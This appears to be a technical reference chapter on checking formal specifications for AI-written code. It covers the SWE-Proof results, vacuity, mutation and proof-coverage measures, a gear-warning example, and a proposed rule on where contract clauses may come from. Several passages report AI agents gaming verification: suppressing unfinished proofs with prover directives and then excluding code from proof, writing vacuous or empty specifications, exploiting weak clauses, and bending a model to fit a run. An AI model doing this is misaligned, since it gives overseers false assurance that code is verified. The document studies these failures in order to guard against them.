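*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a specification helps an agent repair real software. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a patch for each of 500 reported problems from public Python projects, and a patch counted as successful if it passed tests that the agent could not see. The researchers compared several conditions, and they ran those involving a prover with three different provers.

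| What the agent had or did | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| The problem report and the project's code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a prover; the agent wrote its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the code, plus the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The report and the code, plus a prover and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing a specification and proving code against it barely improved the result, while a correct specification raised it by about 10 points on average. Of that gain, 3.2 points came from localisation alone, because the specification also showed which functions needed changing. The rest of the specification accounted for about 6.9 points.

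The supplied specifications contained information the agent otherwise lacked. Another agent had written them after seeing the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and had adjusted them so that a program satisfying the specification should pass those tests. The researchers checked that the specifications did not reveal the fix, but the specifications did make clear what the developers wanted.

Another condition suggests that this information mattered more than the proof. With a correct specification in structured English and no prover, the agent resolved 97.8 percent of the problems, more than with any formal version. The researchers argue that a formal specification protects better on inputs outside the tests. With the English version, the result fell to 80.0 percent once auditors searched for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. With the formal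 versions, 93.6 to 95.0 percent passed the tests and also had a verified program that matched the patch. But a proof permits any difference from the developers' patch that the specification allows. Because the two checks differ in this way, the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from formality.

When the agent wrote its own specification, it could usually prove the code, but the specifications were often poor. Between 84.0 and 85.4 percent of the problems ended with a successful patch and a matching program that the prover accepted, nearly the same as the success rate on tests alone. In a separate trial, the agent wrote only a specification and a program to show that the specification could be satisfied. Panels of three AI auditors then looked for faults in each specification, and 46.0 to 61.4 percent passed, depending on the prover.

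Omission was the most common defect. On average, 42.5 percent of the specifications did not cover all the behaviour the problem report required, usually because the agent had specified too few of the functions involved. The specification rejected the intended behaviour in 13.1 percent of cases, accepted a faulty version of a specified function in 3.9 percent, and made false assumptions about existing functions in 0 to 5.0 percent. These figures come from AI auditors, which can miss defects. Single-function tasks, such as those of Qian and colleagues, might produce a different mix of defects.

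The auditors also examined the specifications that the agent wrote while producing patches. They did not see the patches or their test results. They rejected 92.3 percent of the specifications for unresolved problems, and even for resolved problems, where the patch passed every hidden test, they rejected 50.5 percent. A hard problem can cause both a bad specification and a bad patch, so this difference doesn't show that one caused the other.

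## How can one measure whether a specification says enough?

Structural coverage analysis finds code that no test has run. A team that proves its code correct needs a similar analysis to find behaviour that no clause of the specification restricts. Researchers have developed several, and most can distinguish a vague specification from a precise one. But most measure precision by comparing the specification with the program, which can make the results unreliable when the program is wrong.

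The faulty gear warning computes L and (S or U), although the requirement is L and S and U. Somebody might write any of these clauses for it:

- The weak clause: if the aircraft is not low, the warning is off.
- The copied clause: the warning is on exactly when the aircraft is low and either slow or gear-up.
- The correct clause: the warning is on exactly when the aircraft is low, slow and gear-up.

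A prover can verify the faulty function against the weak clause and the copied clause, but not against the correct clause.

### Complete and correct

One can think of a specification as the set of input-output pairs it permits. The gear warning has eight combinations of L, S and U and two possible outputs, which makes 16 pairs. Any program produces eight of them, one for each combination.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to define two properties. A specification is sound if it permits every pair the program produces, and complete if it permits no others. A successful proof establishes only soundness. The weak clause permits 12 pairs, including all eight that the faulty program produces, so it is sound but incomplete. The copied clause permits exactly those eight, so it is both sound and complete.

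Neither property involves the requirement. A specification is correct if it permits what the requirement permits, and the copied clause fails that test for two combinations, low-slow-gear-down and low-fast-gear-up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limit: their definitions measure how tightly a specification describes the implementation, and they do not try to infer an intention that is absent from the code. (DO-333's completeness check is different, because it concerns the intended function.)

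### Vacuity checks

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds for a reason that has nothing to do with the code. For example, if one engineer adds a precondition that the height is at least 100 feet and another adds one that it is at most 50, no height satisfies both. The prover considers only inputs that satisfy the preconditions, so it will accept any postcondition. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, show an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, where a contradictory precondition makes the prover accept the postcondition 2 = 3.

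A simple check is to insert a false statement into the program and have the prover try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict one another or the program can never reach that point. Silva and colleagues note that this check produces many warnings.

Another check is whether the precondition accepts inputs that the program handles properly. *Spec-Harness* applies this to Houdini, an older tool that generates many candidate clauses from templates and deletes those that the prover refutes. Because the prover assumes preconditions are true, it never refutes them, and contradictory ones accumulate. On a set of 120 Java methods, Houdini's specifications passed the prover 94 percent of the time, more often than those of any language model tested. But across two benchmarks, 90.7 percent of its verified specifications that had a postcondition also had a precondition that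 excluded every valid input tried.

Models can also get a proof by writing almost no specification. Among 14,936 verified specifications from templates, program traces and language models, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. With one combination of model and prompt, all 255 outputs that passed verification on one benchmark were the original program with no specification added.

Some of these gaps can be found without running a prover. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that raises a serious warning if a contract's postconditions mention none of the inputs or restrict none of the outputs, and milder warnings if they cover only some. The researchers ran it on six real verified systems, and it led them to five faulty specifications. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where the contracts for the main encrypt and decrypt functions would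 have accepted a function that returned a single zero byte whatever the input.

In the gear example, the checker would give the weak clause its mildest warning because the clause mentions height but not speed or gear. The copied clause would pass because it mentions all three.

### Changing the program

Mutation gives a finer measure. A tool first proves that the original program meets its specification, then makes many altered copies, called mutants, and tries to prove each one against the same specification. If a proof succeeds, the specification permits that mutant's behaviour. The score is the share of mutants whose proofs fail.

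*Spec-Harness* applies a score of this kind, taken from an earlier benchmark, to the function from the previous section that swaps the case of a letter. The function had 33 mutants. The model's contract, which the prover had accepted although it was inadequate, scored 0.36. An empty contract scored 0.09. An exact contract scored 0.94, which is the maximum (31 out of 33) because two of the mutants behave just like the original.

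The three scores are in the right order, but a writer can't tell from them what to fix. The model's contract had a second defect, a precondition that excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. Removing that precondition raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.39. The empty contract scored above zero only because the prover couldn't complete a range check in some of the mutated code.

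Such accidents are common. In the 55 specifications the researchers examined, only 27 percent of the detected mutants violated a postcondition. The rest were counted as detected because the prover ran out of time or some unrelated check failed. The score still agreed fairly well with human ratings of completeness (a rank correlation of 0.72), so it is a reasonable way to rank specifications.

The gear warning shows a more serious problem. The table lists six mutants of the faulty function, and one of them is the correct program.

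| Mutant of L and (S or U) | Weak clause | Copied clause |
|---|---|---|
| L or (S or U) | Rejects | Rejects |
| S or U | Rejects | Rejects |
| L and S | Accepts | Rejects |
| L and U | Accepts | Rejects |
| Always off | Accepts | Rejects |
| L and (S and U), the correct program | Accepts | Rejects |
| Score | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The weak clause loses a point because it accepts the correct program, while the copied clause gains a point for rejecting that program. The correct clause gets no score because the tool must first prove that the original program satisfies it, and that proof fails.

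This does not depend on the choice of clauses. A specification faithful to the requirement has to accept the correct program. If the code is faulty and the correct program is among its mutants, a specification that scores 100 percent has rejected the correct program and is therefore wrong. In this example, the strongest faithful specification that the prover would accept for the faulty code rejects three of the six mutants.

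*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mutation score to guide a model as it writes a specification. The model drafts a specification for part of a C program, and a tool creates variants of the code that behave differently. Any variants that the specification fails to reject go to the model, which tries to strengthen the specification until the score reaches a threshold or the attempts run out. If the code were the faulty gear warning and the specification contained the weak clause, this loop could show the model the correct program as a variant that its specification should have rejected.

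The danger is smaller when *SpecSyn* is used as intended. The user supplies the important properties as separate assertions, and the model writes supporting specifications for the functions underneath. Used this way, the tool proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs, compared with 883 for the coding agent Codex. A supporting specification can safely describe what the code does, as a loop invariant can, provided that the top-level property comes from a source other than the code. The final proof will then still fail if the gear warning is faulty.

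### Changing the specification

IronSpec mutates the specification instead of the program. If the program also satisfies a stronger version of the specification, the original allows something the program never does, and someone should ask whether the specification was meant to allow it.

Suppose the contract requires the warning to be off at 1,000 feet or higher. The tool might change 1,000 to 999. The new clause is stronger, and the proof still succeeds because the code never warns at 800 feet or higher. An engineer might then notice that the contract doesn't specify whether the warning should be on or off from 800 to 999 feet.

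The tool discards mutants that are equivalent to the original or weaker, since the program must satisfy them. It also discards mutants that make the specification vacuous, then reruns the full proof on the rest. Across all the specifications Goldweber and colleagues tested, 61 mutants survived, and they judged 13 to be false alarms. The survivors led them to faults in two real systems, including a file server whose contract could have been satisfied by an implementation that always returned an error.

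This method would not flag the copied clause. The clause permits exactly what the faulty program does, so any stronger clause would exclude one of the program's outputs, and the proof would fail. Goldweber and colleagues concede that there may be no surviving mutant when the specification and the code are both faulty, but they call this case rare. It may have been rare when people wrote both by hand, but a model that writes the specification from the code can copy the code's faults into it.

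### Wrong outputs

Rerunning a whole proof for every mutant is slow. On a large blockchain system, IronSpec took between 80 and 162 minutes per part of the specification, using a cluster of 21 servers. A faster method pairs an input with a wrong output and checks whether the specification rejects the pair, without running the code through the prover again.

*Spec-Harness* creates wrong outputs by making small changes to the right one, such as adding 1 to a number. The tool replaces the function body with a stub that fixes the input and output, then uses the prover to attempt two separate proofs, one that the specification accepts the pair and one that it rejects it. If neither succeeds, the tool leaves the pair out of the score so that a timeout doesn't count as a detection. The tool also checks that the specification accepts right outputs, since a postcondition of "false" would reject every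 wrong one.

Of 14,934 verified specifications, 65.2 percent accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs, but only 40.1 percent rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and 35.6 percent did both. Two Java programmers who rated 100 specifications by hand agreed with the tool's result on 67, so these figures are rough.

The scores also helped models write better specifications. When Codex could consult them, the share of its specifications that passed both thresholds rose from 60 to 75 percent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 percent on another, measured on examples it had not seen. Claude Code also improved, but the prover accepted fewer of its specifications, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

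Huang and colleagues used the rejection rate to train models. Their tool runs the program on chosen inputs, and a language model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might permit. They call these input-output pairs "implementation-impossible". On 232 programs not used in training, their largest model's specifications rejected 24.3 percent of the pairs with one attempt and 27.0 percent with eight. Before this training, the rates were 18.2 and 21.4 percent. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, reached 19.6 and 26.3 percent.

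One of their examples resembles the gear warning. A function searches a list for a name and returns true if it finds it. The program's original specification required only that the name be present whenever the function returns true, so a function that always returned false would have satisfied it. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained on a reward other than the rejection rate added a requirement that the function return true if the name is the first item, and its specification rejected five. The model trained on the rejection rate required the function to return true wherever the name appears in the list, and its specification rejected all eight.

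That was a real improvement, because the search function was right. The same reward has a different effect on the faulty gear warning. A candidate gets 0.05 if the tool can extract a program from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles, and another 0.30 if the prover accepts it. If the proof succeeds, the candidate also gets up to 0.50 in proportion to the wrong outputs it rejects. The gear warning has one wrong output for each of the eight combinations of L, S and U, which is the opposite of what the program returns.

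| Specification | Proof of the faulty code | "Wrong" outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clause | Succeeds | 4 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Copied clause | Succeeds | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Correct clause | Fails | 6 of 8, not counted | 0.20 |

When the aircraft is low and fast with its gear up, the program turns the warning on, so the tool records "off" as the impossible output. But the requirement specifies "off" in this case. The correct clause permits "off", and the tool would lower the clause's score for that even if it did not require the proof to succeed.

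A model trained this way on faulty programs would therefore learn to describe their faults exactly. Huang and colleagues set out to describe existing programs, and the reward suits that purpose. However, a high score does not show that the program does what its users need.

### Wrong outputs from a trusted solution

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* takes its right answers from a trusted source, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with accepted solutions and an average of 756 input-output pairs each. The researchers mutated each solution to get ten wrong outputs per problem. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every right pair and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one.

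Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications passing (28.05 percent), and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with two (1.22 percent). A specification could fail for reasons other than being wrong. Many of the models' specifications failed on syntax, and the proofs were hard to find. Even for specifications that experts had written and reviewed, Gemini could prove acceptance of all the right pairs in only 30.49 percent of cases.

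The wrong outputs did not change the results for any of the six models, because every specification that accepted all the right pairs also passed the test with wrong outputs. The researchers suggest that specifications that accept all the right pairs on simple problems are perhaps usually precise. But the test used only ten wrong outputs per problem, and it required no proof when the checking model judged that a specification rejected an output.

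Still, the copied clause would fail here, because the trusted solution keeps the warning off for a low, fast aircraft with its gear up, and the clause does not permit that. A trusted solution is hard to get, however. A benchmark has one because somebody has already solved the problem, but a team writing a new gear warning usually doesn't. According to the paper, the method needs no reference program and could run on a written requirement, a function signature, and examples of right and wrong behaviour supplied by the user.

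### Which code did the proof need?

Proof-based coverage is the closest counterpart to structural coverage, because it reports on individual pieces of code. Many provers work by contradiction, turning the program and its specification into logical facts, adding the claim that the postcondition is false, and using a solver to check whether all of these can be true at once. If they can't, the postcondition is proved. The solver can then report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the facts that is enough to produce the contradiction. If a tool labels each fact with the line it came from, the core shows which lines the proof used, and any other line could change without affecting the proof.

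In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) developed this idea for models of systems that run step by step. Their algorithm looks for a small set of model elements that is enough to prove a property. The result links that property to the parts of the design that make it true, and they describe it as traceability information.

ProofPulse does something similar for Dafny programs and sorts the code into three groups. Some lines help prove a postcondition. Others help only with side checks, such as whether an array index is in range. The rest contribute to no proof.

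Suppose the faulty gear warning has three lines. The first computes L, whether the aircraft is low, the second stores "S or U" as X, and the third returns "L and X". A proof of the weak clause needs only the first and third lines. The second would be reported as uncovered, and an engineer would see that the specification does not constrain speed or gear. Unlike ordinary coverage, the method would also flag the stray line from an earlier example that reset another system's counter, because a proof about the warning never needs that line.

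Code layout matters here, as it did for MC/DC. If the programmer writes the whole expression on one line, the proof of the weak clause uses that line, and a tool that reports by line shows nothing missing. Silva and colleagues list reporting within expressions as future work.

They compared their tool with human judgements of 252 model-written programs. It never called a strong postcondition weak, but of the 34 that people had judged weak, it passed 21 as fully covered. The reported precision was still 0.90 because most of the postconditions were strong. A proof can use every line and still establish very little, just as a test can run every line and check almost nothing. Solvers may also put unnecessary facts in a core, which inflates coverage. Without an extra step to shrink the cores, the tool passed 24 of the weak postconditions instead of 21.

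The copied clause again scores well. Its proof depends on L, S, U and every operator connecting them, so coverage is complete however the programmer lays out the code.

### Where the right answer comes from

The methods differ less in how they work than in what they treat as right.

| Method | What it treats as right | Result for the copied clause |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity checks | Nothing in particular; they look for proofs and contracts with no content | Passes |
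| Mutating the program | The code | Rejects every mutant that behaves differently |
| Mutating the specification | The code | No stronger clause survives |
| Wrong outputs in *SpecRL* | The code | 100 percent |
| Wrong outputs in *Spec-Harness* | The benchmark's implementation, which is also the code that the model describes | 100 percent |
| Wrong outputs in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* | A trusted solution | Fails on right outputs |
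| Proof-based coverage | The code | Every line covered |

Most of these scores are therefore useful only when they are low. A low score points to behaviour that the specification leaves open, unless the prover stopped without reaching a result. A high score shows that the specification describes the code closely. That is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to trust the code, and in that case the proof would matter much less.

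### Checking a specification against tests

Tests can also be used to check a specification against the requirement. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* with 110 Dafny programs, each with an English description and a set of tests. Dafny tries to prove each test's assertion from the function's contract alone, without running the test or using the function's body, so the test checks the specification instead of the code.

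In the earlier test, at 500 feet and 200 knots with one leg unlocked, the warning should be off. The weak clause doesn't specify the warning below 800 feet, so the prover can't prove the test's assertion. The copied clause requires the warning to be on, so the assertion is false. The assertion can be proved only with the correct clause, and the proof of the function's body then fails, which reveals the wrong "or" in the body.

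The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together and got specifications that passed both the proof and the tests for 108 of the 110 programs. They compared one specification for each program with an expert's and found 106 equivalent. In the other four, the model had followed the code where it differed from the description. For example, one description allowed any position where a value occurs in a list, but the code returned the first, and the model's postcondition required that.

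Ordinary tests missed this, since the first position is an acceptable answer. The researchers caught it with tests that ought to fail. For the list 3, 2, 1, 3, it should be impossible to prove from the contract that a search for 3 returns the first position, because the description also allows the last. When the prover did prove it, the researchers knew the contract was too strong. After they reported such results to Claude, it corrected all four specifications.

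Goldweber and colleagues use small proofs similarly. A tester picks an input and an output, decides whether the system should allow that pair, and uses the prover to check whether the specification matches that decision. In a blockchain protocol called QBFT, this exposed three faults in the description of what an attacker can do. The first made the attacker too weak and the other two made it too strong. The safety proof had succeeded only because the faults cancelled out, and it failed when the researchers corrected the first one. They found this without being experts in the protocol, though a tester who misunderstood it could have approved the wrong behaviour.

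Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a specification can fit them too closely. *Spec-Harness* describes how Daikon, a tool that infers specifications from program runs, handled an absolute-value function. Daikon's typical postcondition covered only three inputs from those runs and let each of them produce any of three recorded outputs. A model that can see the tests, as the models in Faria and colleagues' experiment could, could fit them too closely in the same way. *Spec-Harness* guards against this by keeping the examples used for scoring separate from those the agent can consult.

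The programs that Faria and colleagues used were also correct, apart from small differences between code and description, so the experiment doesn't show how often tests would catch a clause copied from a real fault. For the gear warning, only two of the eight input combinations would expose the copied clause: low and slow with the gear down, and low and fast with the gear up. A surviving mutant could help to find those cases. The weak clause accepts both the faulty code and the mutant L and (S and U), and a tool can search for an input on which the two programs disagree. If it returns low, fast and gear up, the engineer can look up the expected result in the requirement.

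## What would the equivalent rule say?

Since contract clauses do the job in a proof that expected results do in a test, an equivalent of the aviation rule has to control where the clauses come from. The wording below is this reference's own, not that of any authority or standards body:

> Nobody, human or AI, may derive a contract clause from the program, its proof, or the reasoning of whoever wrote them. Each clause must trace to a statement of need fixed before the program existed. If the program does something that no clause explains, this may raise a question about the requirements, but the answer may not come from the program. Proof annotations are exempt, because the prover checks them.

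"Working" covers notes and drafts. For a language model, it also covers the model's reasoning and the conversation in which it wrote the code. For the gear warning, the statement of need is the high-level requirement. The clause "on exactly when L, S and U are all true" traces to the requirement's conditions on height, speed and gear. The clause with "or" traces only to the faulty function, so the rule excludes it even though the prover accepts it.

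### How far the exemption reaches

Loop invariants and lemmas are easier to exempt than contracts of internal functions. The prover checks an internal function's postcondition against the function's body and checks its precondition at every call, so such a contract often works like a lemma.

This is safe only if the outermost clauses describe the system's real inputs and outputs. Suppose the function that computes *all_locked* wrongly returns true when any one leg is locked, and its contract has the same error. If the warning's clause refers only to *all_locked*, both proofs succeed, and the crew gets no warning when one leg jams. If the clause refers to the three leg sensors instead, the proof of the warning fails.

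The exemption should therefore cover an internal contract only when it helps prove an outer clause about the sensors and the alarm. It can't cover a contract that the team presents as a low-level requirement, as Airbus does in unit proof, because the team then judges the function against that contract.

### Provenance

Each clause needs a record of the sentence it expresses, with an explanation where the connection isn't obvious. As with tests, this record proves little by itself, so a reviewer has to derive the clause again from the requirement.

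Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. A reviewer of the gear warning could therefore write down the required result for all eight combinations of L, S and U before reading the model's clause. Because of the "or", the clause's results would then differ from the reviewer's in two of those combinations.

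Some clauses have no source in the high-level requirement. The precondition that *height* is not negative needs another source, such as the altimeter's specification. A derived requirement, such as the zero-feet rule for invalid readings, needs a recorded design decision that the safety engineers have reviewed. If a programmer discovers the need for one only while coding, as with the flickering leg sensor, the programmer asks those engineers about it. Their recorded answer becomes the source for the next version of the program.

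### Withheld information

Whoever writes the clauses gets the requirement, the function's name and the types of its inputs and output, but not its body, the prover's messages or the builder's conversation. This is easier to enforce with a language model than with an engineer, because a team can record everything a session reads. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 already requires US military software projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The candidate rule would also require a record of the prompts.

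Sion and April's framework also hides the verifier's tests from the builder. When a test fails, the builder gets only the input, the program's behaviour and the guarantee the program broke, so it can't fit the program to the test code.

A proof can't work quite like this, because the builder needs the clauses to write annotations that connect the code to them. Seeing the clauses does less harm than seeing a few tests would, because the proof covers every permitted input, so the program can't pass by memorising a few cases. A builder can still exploit a weak clause, as happened with the sorting function that returned an empty list. The team should therefore hide from the builder any tests it keeps as a backup to the proof.

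### Freezing and logged change

Sion and April propose a document called a Verification Contract, which a person approves before any implementation exists. For each requirement, it lists falsifiable guarantees and the evidence needed to support them. In their example, a requirement that users can read only their own documents becomes four guarantees, including that the system rejects an expired login token and never returns a deleted document. The contract also records an open question, whether an administrator may read everything. Their experiment gave the verifiers the specification directly, so it didn't test whether such a contract helps.

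If a frozen clause turns out to be wrong, the team has to change it. The owner of the requirement should approve the change, and the log should record the old text, the new text, the reason and the source. A failed proof is not a sufficient reason, but confirmation from the altimeter's maker that the device never sends a negative height is.

The log has to include assumptions too. One of Philipp's agents suppressed proofs that it could not complete. It first used a SPARK instruction that makes the prover accept a statement without proof. After the project's instruction file forbade this use, the agent marked many parts of the code as outside the proof instead. The project could not ban that marking altogether, because the code for network connections needs it, so it relied on written instructions and human review. A simple script could help by comparing each version with the frozen one and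 stopping for approval whenever a clause, an assumption or an excluded region has changed.

Teams may find it hard to follow the prescribed order. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, recommends writing formal interfaces before generating code, but reports that in his own case study they were added afterwards. A dated record would at least show when the interfaces were written.

### Coverage in both directions

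The team must match every sentence of the requirement to a clause and check that no clause lacks a matching sentence. It must also use the mutants and proof-based coverage described in the previous section to look for program behaviour that no clause restricts.

The weak clause from that section, for example, accepts the mutant L and S. The quickest repair would be to strengthen the clause until it matches the existing code, but this would also copy any faulty "or". Under the candidate rule, the engineer instead checks the requirement to see whether the gear position matters. It does, because the requirement mentions a leg that is not locked down, so the engineer derives the new clause from that phrase.

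If the requirement doesn't specify the behaviour, as with the unexplained maintenance switch, the question should go to the requirement's owner. Until somebody answers it, the evidence should list the behaviour as unresolved. Sion and April's proposed report can record this because it marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and names whatever the checks did not reach. They leave out an overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

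### A reference outside the system

A model can write a clause before any code exists, trace it to the right sentence, and still misread that sentence. Finding this error requires an answer from a person or system that does not share the misreading.

Cryptography has an advantage here because its code can be checked against official test vectors (inputs with published outputs) and established implementations. Philipp did not separately audit the tests the agents generated, and treated comparison with outside implementations such as OpenSSH as the independent safeguard.

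Nobody publishes test vectors for a custom gear warning. The team could ask pilots and system engineers to describe a set of flights, such as a normal approach, a jammed leg, a take-off and a go-around, and say when the alarm should sound in each. The pilots should write their answers before they see the software requirements, because otherwise they may repeat a mistake in the requirements. The set will be small, and its answers can be wrong. Even official vectors can miss a fault if a team runs too few of them, as happened with the FrodoKEM encoder.

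### Comparison with other proposals

Sion and April give five principles for separating the builder from the verifier. They wrote them mainly for tests, but most also apply to contract clauses.

| Principle | What it requires | Nearest part of the candidate rule |
|---|---|---|
| No self-certification | The builder's own tests never count as evidence by themselves | Provenance |
| Information asymmetry | The builder sees counterexamples but not the verifier's tests | Withheld information, in the other direction |
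| Specification before code | The verifier writes and freezes its first tests before seeing the program | Withheld information and freezing |
| Verify, do not repair | The verifier demonstrates faults but does not fix them | None |
| Explicit residual uncertainty | The evidence lists what nobody verified, and a person decides on release | Unexplained behaviour stays an open question |

The candidate rule should probably borrow "verify, do not repair". In a proof, this would mean that the session repairing the code and annotations can't edit the clauses, and the session writing the clauses can't edit the code.

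Sion and April also adapt three kinds of independence from IEEE 1012, a standard on software verification. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files. Managerial independence means that the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means that the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success. The candidate rule covers only technical independence, so a clause writer rewarded for completed proofs could follow the rule and still choose clauses that are easy to prove.

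Philipp's process separates the roles less, since the same agent writes the contracts and then the code. A person reviews the contracts against the published standard. When a proof fails, the agent is allowed to change preconditions and postconditions. Under the candidate rule, any such change to an outermost contract would go to the log for approval.

This would slow the process down, but it could still take less human time than writing and proving the code by hand. The agent's version of FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version. Both proofs showed only freedom from run-time errors, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. Even if independent work on the clauses added 40 hours, the total would be about a fifth of the developer's 240 hours.

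Farchi relies most heavily on the specification. A person resolves its ambiguities and reviews the formal interfaces that the AI drafts, but nobody has to read the generated code. He acknowledges that his proofs don't show that the code satisfies the specification, because they concern only the specification itself. The candidate rule assumes that a prover shows this.

Ghanem prefers provers and other deterministic tools wherever they can check the relevant property, because they don't share a language model's blind spots. He would not require a person at every check, but people would keep authority over the specification, accountability for the system, and the power to stop it. The exemption for proof annotations fits this division between tools and people well.

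### The candidate rule against the five failures

The table applies each part of the rule to the five ways in which a valid proof can accompany a wrong program.

| Part | Specification repeats the code | Shared misreading | Omitted property | Specification too weak | Unproved assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Catches, if a reviewer reworks the clause | Misses, unless the reviewer reads the sentence differently | Misses | Misses | Catches a precondition with no source | Reviewer's time on every clause |
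| Withheld information | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents a precondition written to rescue a failed proof | Separate sessions, and clauses that may be hard to prove |
| Freezing and logged change | Catches copying during repairs | Misses | Misses | Catches later weakening | Catches later additions | Delay whenever a clause is wrong |
| Coverage in both directions | Misses | Misses | Catches, if the requirement mentions the property | Catches | Catches, if someone lists the inputs that preconditions exclude | Prover time, and questions for people to answer |
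| Outside reference | Catches in the cases it includes | Catches in the cases it includes | Catches in the cases it includes | Catches wrong results in the cases it includes | Catches in the cases it includes | Finding or creating it |

Only the outside reference offers much protection against a shared misreading. In the earlier example, the clause and the code both use the condition "no leg is locked down". The clause has a clean trace, its author never saw the code, nobody has changed it since, and it rejects every mutant that behaves differently. But a pilot's scenario with one jammed leg would fail and expose the misreading.

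Omission is nearly as difficult. Checking coverage against the requirement finds a forgotten go-around clause only if the requirement mentions go-arounds. Otherwise somebody has to think of go-arounds, and Qian and colleagues' results showed that withholding the code doesn't help with that.

A team can automate most of the withholding and logging, but provenance review and an outside reference take the time of people who understand the aircraft. If that time is short, it seems better to use it first on the outside reference, since this is the only part that can catch all five failures.

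### Objection: failed proofs improve specifications

Farchi's case study gives good evidence for this objection. He specified a banking service in which a transfer must not change the total amount of money. When he asked an AI to prove this, it first pointed out that the formula added up account names instead of balances. It also noticed that nobody had defined "amount of money" exactly, or said whether a balance could become negative. A rule that kept proofs from influencing specifications would have stopped him from acting on these discoveries.

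Under the candidate rule, a failed proof may still raise a question. When the proof of the gear warning fails at −2 feet, the engineer can ask what the altimeter sends near the runway. The rule only forbids adding a precondition on the grounds that it makes the proof succeed. Farchi's method likewise has a person resolve each ambiguity.

Attempting a proof also uncovers only the questions on which the proof depends. The AI's formal interfaces for the same bank allowed a transfer from an account that the stated user did not own. The total stayed the same, so the proof succeeded, and Farchi found the omission by reviewing the interfaces against the earlier specification. His statement of the theorem also gives an account two different new balances if somebody transfers money from that account to itself, but the proof treats the source and destination accounts as distinct.

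The objection has some force because the candidate rule could cause delays. Philipp's agents attribute each failed proof to one of five causes: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement of what the code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. Under the rule, an agent could still deal with bugs, loop invariants and prover limits by itself. A missing clause in an outermost contract would have to wait for a person, and on a large project those waits could use up much of the time the agents save.

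### Objection: old code may be the only record of intent

Many working systems have no usable requirements, but *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI agents can still find bugs in them. The agents read an existing system, such as a database, and write a formal model of it and a set of invariants, which are properties the whole system must keep. In the terms used here, these invariants are contract clauses, not proof annotations. A tool searches the model for violations, and the agents then try to reproduce each one in the real program. They found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68 of those.

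The agents take the invariants from documents, comments, user reports, tests, revision histories and the code itself, and must record the evidence for each one. The kind of evidence matters, as it did for MongoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. MongoDB follows Raft, a published protocol under which an entry counts as committed only once most servers have it in durable storage. But MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, which is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. In the revision history, the agents found the change that introduced this option, and they wrote a weaker invariant to match.

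The candidate rule would accept that invariant if the history shows that the developers chose speed over durability, since this is evidence of intent from outside the program. It would not accept the invariant if an agent had inferred it only from the code, because the code would look the same if somebody had made a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues can be less strict because they are looking for bugs. If an agent copies a fault into an invariant, they miss one bug and are no worse off than before. In an application for approval, the same invariant would count as evidence that the software is correct.

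They do restrict how agents may revise an invariant. An agent can't drop one just because the code violates it, and has to show evidence that the invariant was wrong. In one case, an agent made its model agree with a recorded run of the database Kudu by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The model then matched the run but violated an invariant of the Raft protocol, which exposed the bad repair. Unlike nearly everything else, that invariant came from a reference outside the existing code.

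For old airborne code, a reasonable compromise would be to allow clauses taken from the program but label them as descriptions of current behaviour. A team could use them to check that a rewrite behaves like the original. The clauses should count as evidence of correctness only after someone who knows what the system is for has confirmed them, much as Romanski and colleagues require for reverse-engineered requirements.

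Sometimes the program's present behaviour is what is needed. If a cockpit display works only when the warning signal lasts at least a second, the team can record that minimum as a requirement, because it comes from the display and not from the gear-warning program. Other parts of the old program may have no such outside source, and the clauses describing them would keep the weaker label.

### Objection: the AI may write the requirements too

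*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework for projects that follow DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Fine-tuned language models write both the high-level requirements, as text, and the low-level requirements, as models. With such a tool, a contract clause could trace perfectly to a requirement that the same AI had just written.

A team can apply the rule one level up, so that each high-level requirement traces to an earlier system requirement and none comes from the design or code below it. This only moves the problem unless the chain of requirements ends with the people responsible for the aircraft. Ghanem argues that it has to end there, because no check against a specification can show whether the specification is right. He claims only that the owners of a system are entitled to decide what it should do, not that they are infallible.

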